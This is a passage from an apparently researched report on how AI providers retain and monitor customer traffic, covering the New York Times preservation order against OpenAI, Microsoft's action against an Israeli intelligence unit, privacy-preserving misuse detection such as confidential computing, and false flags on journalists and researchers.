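Once a provider has stored traffic, a court may decide what happens to it. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted, because they might contain evidence relevant to the newspaper's claims.

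The order covered API traffic as well as consumer ChatGPT conversations. It applied even where users had deleted a conversation or OpenAI had promised to delete the data after 30 days. OpenAI said the order didn't affect API customers with zero data retention, because it stored none of their content. The order also excluded ChatGPT Enterprise and the version for universities.

OpenAI's obligation to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, after 136 days. By then, the oldest API requests it had preserved could have been about five and a half months old. These could have included job applicants' CVs sent by a small recruitment firm with a self-service account, kept because of a dispute about newspaper articles. The obligation would not have affected a large customer with zero retention.

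In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to go beyond preserving data and give the plaintiffs 20 million de-identified consumer ChatGPT conversations. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. The sample didn't include API traffic. Wen and Li's tests on redacted interviews showed that removing names gives limited protection.

Stored traffic can help victims as well. Someone suing a stalker might want a provider's logs to prove who ordered a report and when. If the provider deletes them after 30 days, that evidence may be gone before the victim learns the report exists.

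### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

In 2025 Microsoft acted against a customer engaged in surveillance without reading the customer's data. The customer was part of a national military and mainly used cloud storage, so the case serves as a comparison but doesn't show how providers treat small deployers.

Reporting by The Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call prompted the action. In August 2025, they reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military signals intelligence agency, had stored recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, and the company announced a review within about ten days.

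Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said on 25 September that, because of its privacy commitments, the company had investigated without opening the Israeli defence ministry's content. It examined its own business records instead, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. These supported parts of the reporting, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft then disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit within the ministry.

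Smith thanked The Guardian because its sources had information that Microsoft couldn't get because it had agreed not to look at customer content. After an earlier review, Microsoft said in May 2025 that it had found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or its AI to target or harm people in Gaza, but it acknowledged limits on what it could see. A provider that agrees not to look at customers' content can't take much reassurance from finding no evidence of misuse.

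The ban also came late. According to The Guardian, the unit appeared to move the data out of Microsoft's European data centre within days of the August report, several weeks before Microsoft cut off the services.

Business records would be much less useful against a small deployer. A large military customer buys a lot of storage, negotiates contracts and exchanges emails with Microsoft's engineers. A contractor who signs up with a payment card and compiles reports on 25 people may leave no business record beyond a small monthly bill. The provider would then have to rely on the customer's content or on a tip from outside.

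### Monitoring with less exposure

Providers and researchers have suggested several ways to detect misuse while exposing less of customers' data.

| Approach | What it hides | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate analysis | Individual conversations and small groups | A lone deployer whose traffic is below the minimum group size |
| Automated review | The text, from the provider's staff | Cases that depend on facts outside the text |
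| Confidential computing | The data, from whoever runs the computers | Anything the approved software doesn't recognise |
| Checks by the deployer | The text, from the provider | A deployer who is doing the profiling |

Aggregate analysis is better suited to research than enforcement. It could show roughly how common requests for background reports are. But when Anthropic uses Clio to find violators, it has to drop the minimum group sizes, which removes much of the privacy protection.

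#### Automated review

OpenAI's Private Safety Processing is meant to compare requests without letting staff read them. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the content stays in storage that the customer controls, or in OpenAI's storage, encrypted with a key that only the customer has. Software looks for patterns across related requests. If it finds a risk, the customer receives a full alert, while OpenAI learns only the type of activity and its severity, which it can use to decide whether to act.

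OpenAI's approach is more promising against a deployer who profiles people deliberately, because OpenAI would at least receive a signal, whereas Anthropic's system sends its warnings to the customer. But a signal such as "privacy, medium severity" could describe either the market researcher or the watchlist builder. OpenAI would have to trust its software or ask the customer to share the text. If it asked, an innocent researcher might have to give up confidentiality to clear their name, and a guilty customer could share only the harmless parts.

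OpenAI also has a version for some customers from whom it withdraws ordinary zero retention. OpenAI keeps their content in encrypted logs on its own systems, and no person reads them "unless required by applicable law". Customers worried about another preservation order would have good reason to prefer storage they control.

#### Confidential computing

For automated review to work, software has to read text that the provider's staff can't. Confidential computing is one way to arrange this. It uses special hardware to keep data encrypted in memory, so that even the people who run the computer can't read it. A typical system works like this:

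1. The provider loads its detection software into a protected area of the processor.
2. The hardware produces a signed fingerprint of that software. This step is called remote attestation.
3. The customer's system compares the fingerprint with that of a version the customer, or an auditor, has approved.
4. If they match, the customer's system releases the key, and the software decrypts and examines the traffic inside the protected area.
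5. Only the agreed result leaves, such as a category and a severity.

With attestation, the customer doesn't have to rely solely on the provider's promise that nobody will look at its conversations. But attestation proves only which software ran, not that the software was accurate or that its results revealed little. Software that returned a 500-word summary of each flagged conversation would pass attestation and give the customer almost no privacy. The customer also has to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

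Someone has to inspect the detection software before approving it, because otherwise its fingerprint gives little assurance. But letting every customer inspect it would also let violators learn how to avoid detection. An independent auditor could inspect it in secret, but would have to approve each new version, and providers update their classifiers often. In the 2026 talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali argues that this kind of technology can improve both safety and privacy, but lists updates, appeals and incidents among its challenges.

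In detecting profiling, confidential computing would be most useful for counting repeated names. The software could detect that a customer had sent the names of the same 25 people every week and report only the repetition. It still couldn't determine whether those people were research panel volunteers who had signed consent forms.

#### Checks by the deployer

A deployer can often judge its own users better than a provider can. For example, a bank's security staff could find out why an employee looked up a former partner without the provider reading anything.

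Deployer checks work only if the deployer wants to catch the offender. A firm that sells secret background checks has no reason to report itself, and a contractor working alone would be investigating their own conduct. These checks can therefore replace some monitoring of end users, but not the provider's monitoring of deployers.

### False flags on journalists and researchers

A reporter's work can look much like forbidden profiling. A reporter investigating a city official may upload leaked messages, ask who is connected to whom, and return to the same names for months. Anthropic exempts journalism from its surveillance rules, but a classifier can't easily distinguish a reporter from a rival politician's researcher, and it may flag the conversation before anyone considers the exemption.

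The flag could do harm even if the provider never bans the reporter. One of the provider's employees might read documents that a source handed over in confidence. The provider might keep them for up to two years, during which a court could demand them. The documents could identify the source even without a name, for example if only three people attended the meeting they describe. If the provider suspends the account, the reporter may have to choose between losing access and explaining an unpublished story in an appeal.

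Researchers who study profiling have a similar problem because they have to profile people. To a provider, the experiments by Lermen and colleagues and by Wen and Li would look much like a deanonymisation service under development. Chen and colleagues had their volunteers' consent, but their requests may not have shown it. A ban during such a study could delay evidence that providers need. No provider publishes how many journalists or researchers it flags by mistake.

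A reporter can avoid this exposure by running an open-weight model on their own computer, or reduce it by using a Bedrock model that allows zero retention. Stalkers can use both options too. The reporter may have to accept a weaker model, and a freelancer may not know these options exist.

Providers could reduce the harm without giving up detection. They could delete flagged content as soon as a reviewer clears it, and tell customers when a person has read their data, unless that would compromise an investigation. They could also let newsrooms and universities register in advance, much as Anthropic lets security professionals apply for its Cyber Verification Program. Registration would have to be open to freelancers, who are the least likely to have a negotiated contract or a lawyer to handle an appeal.
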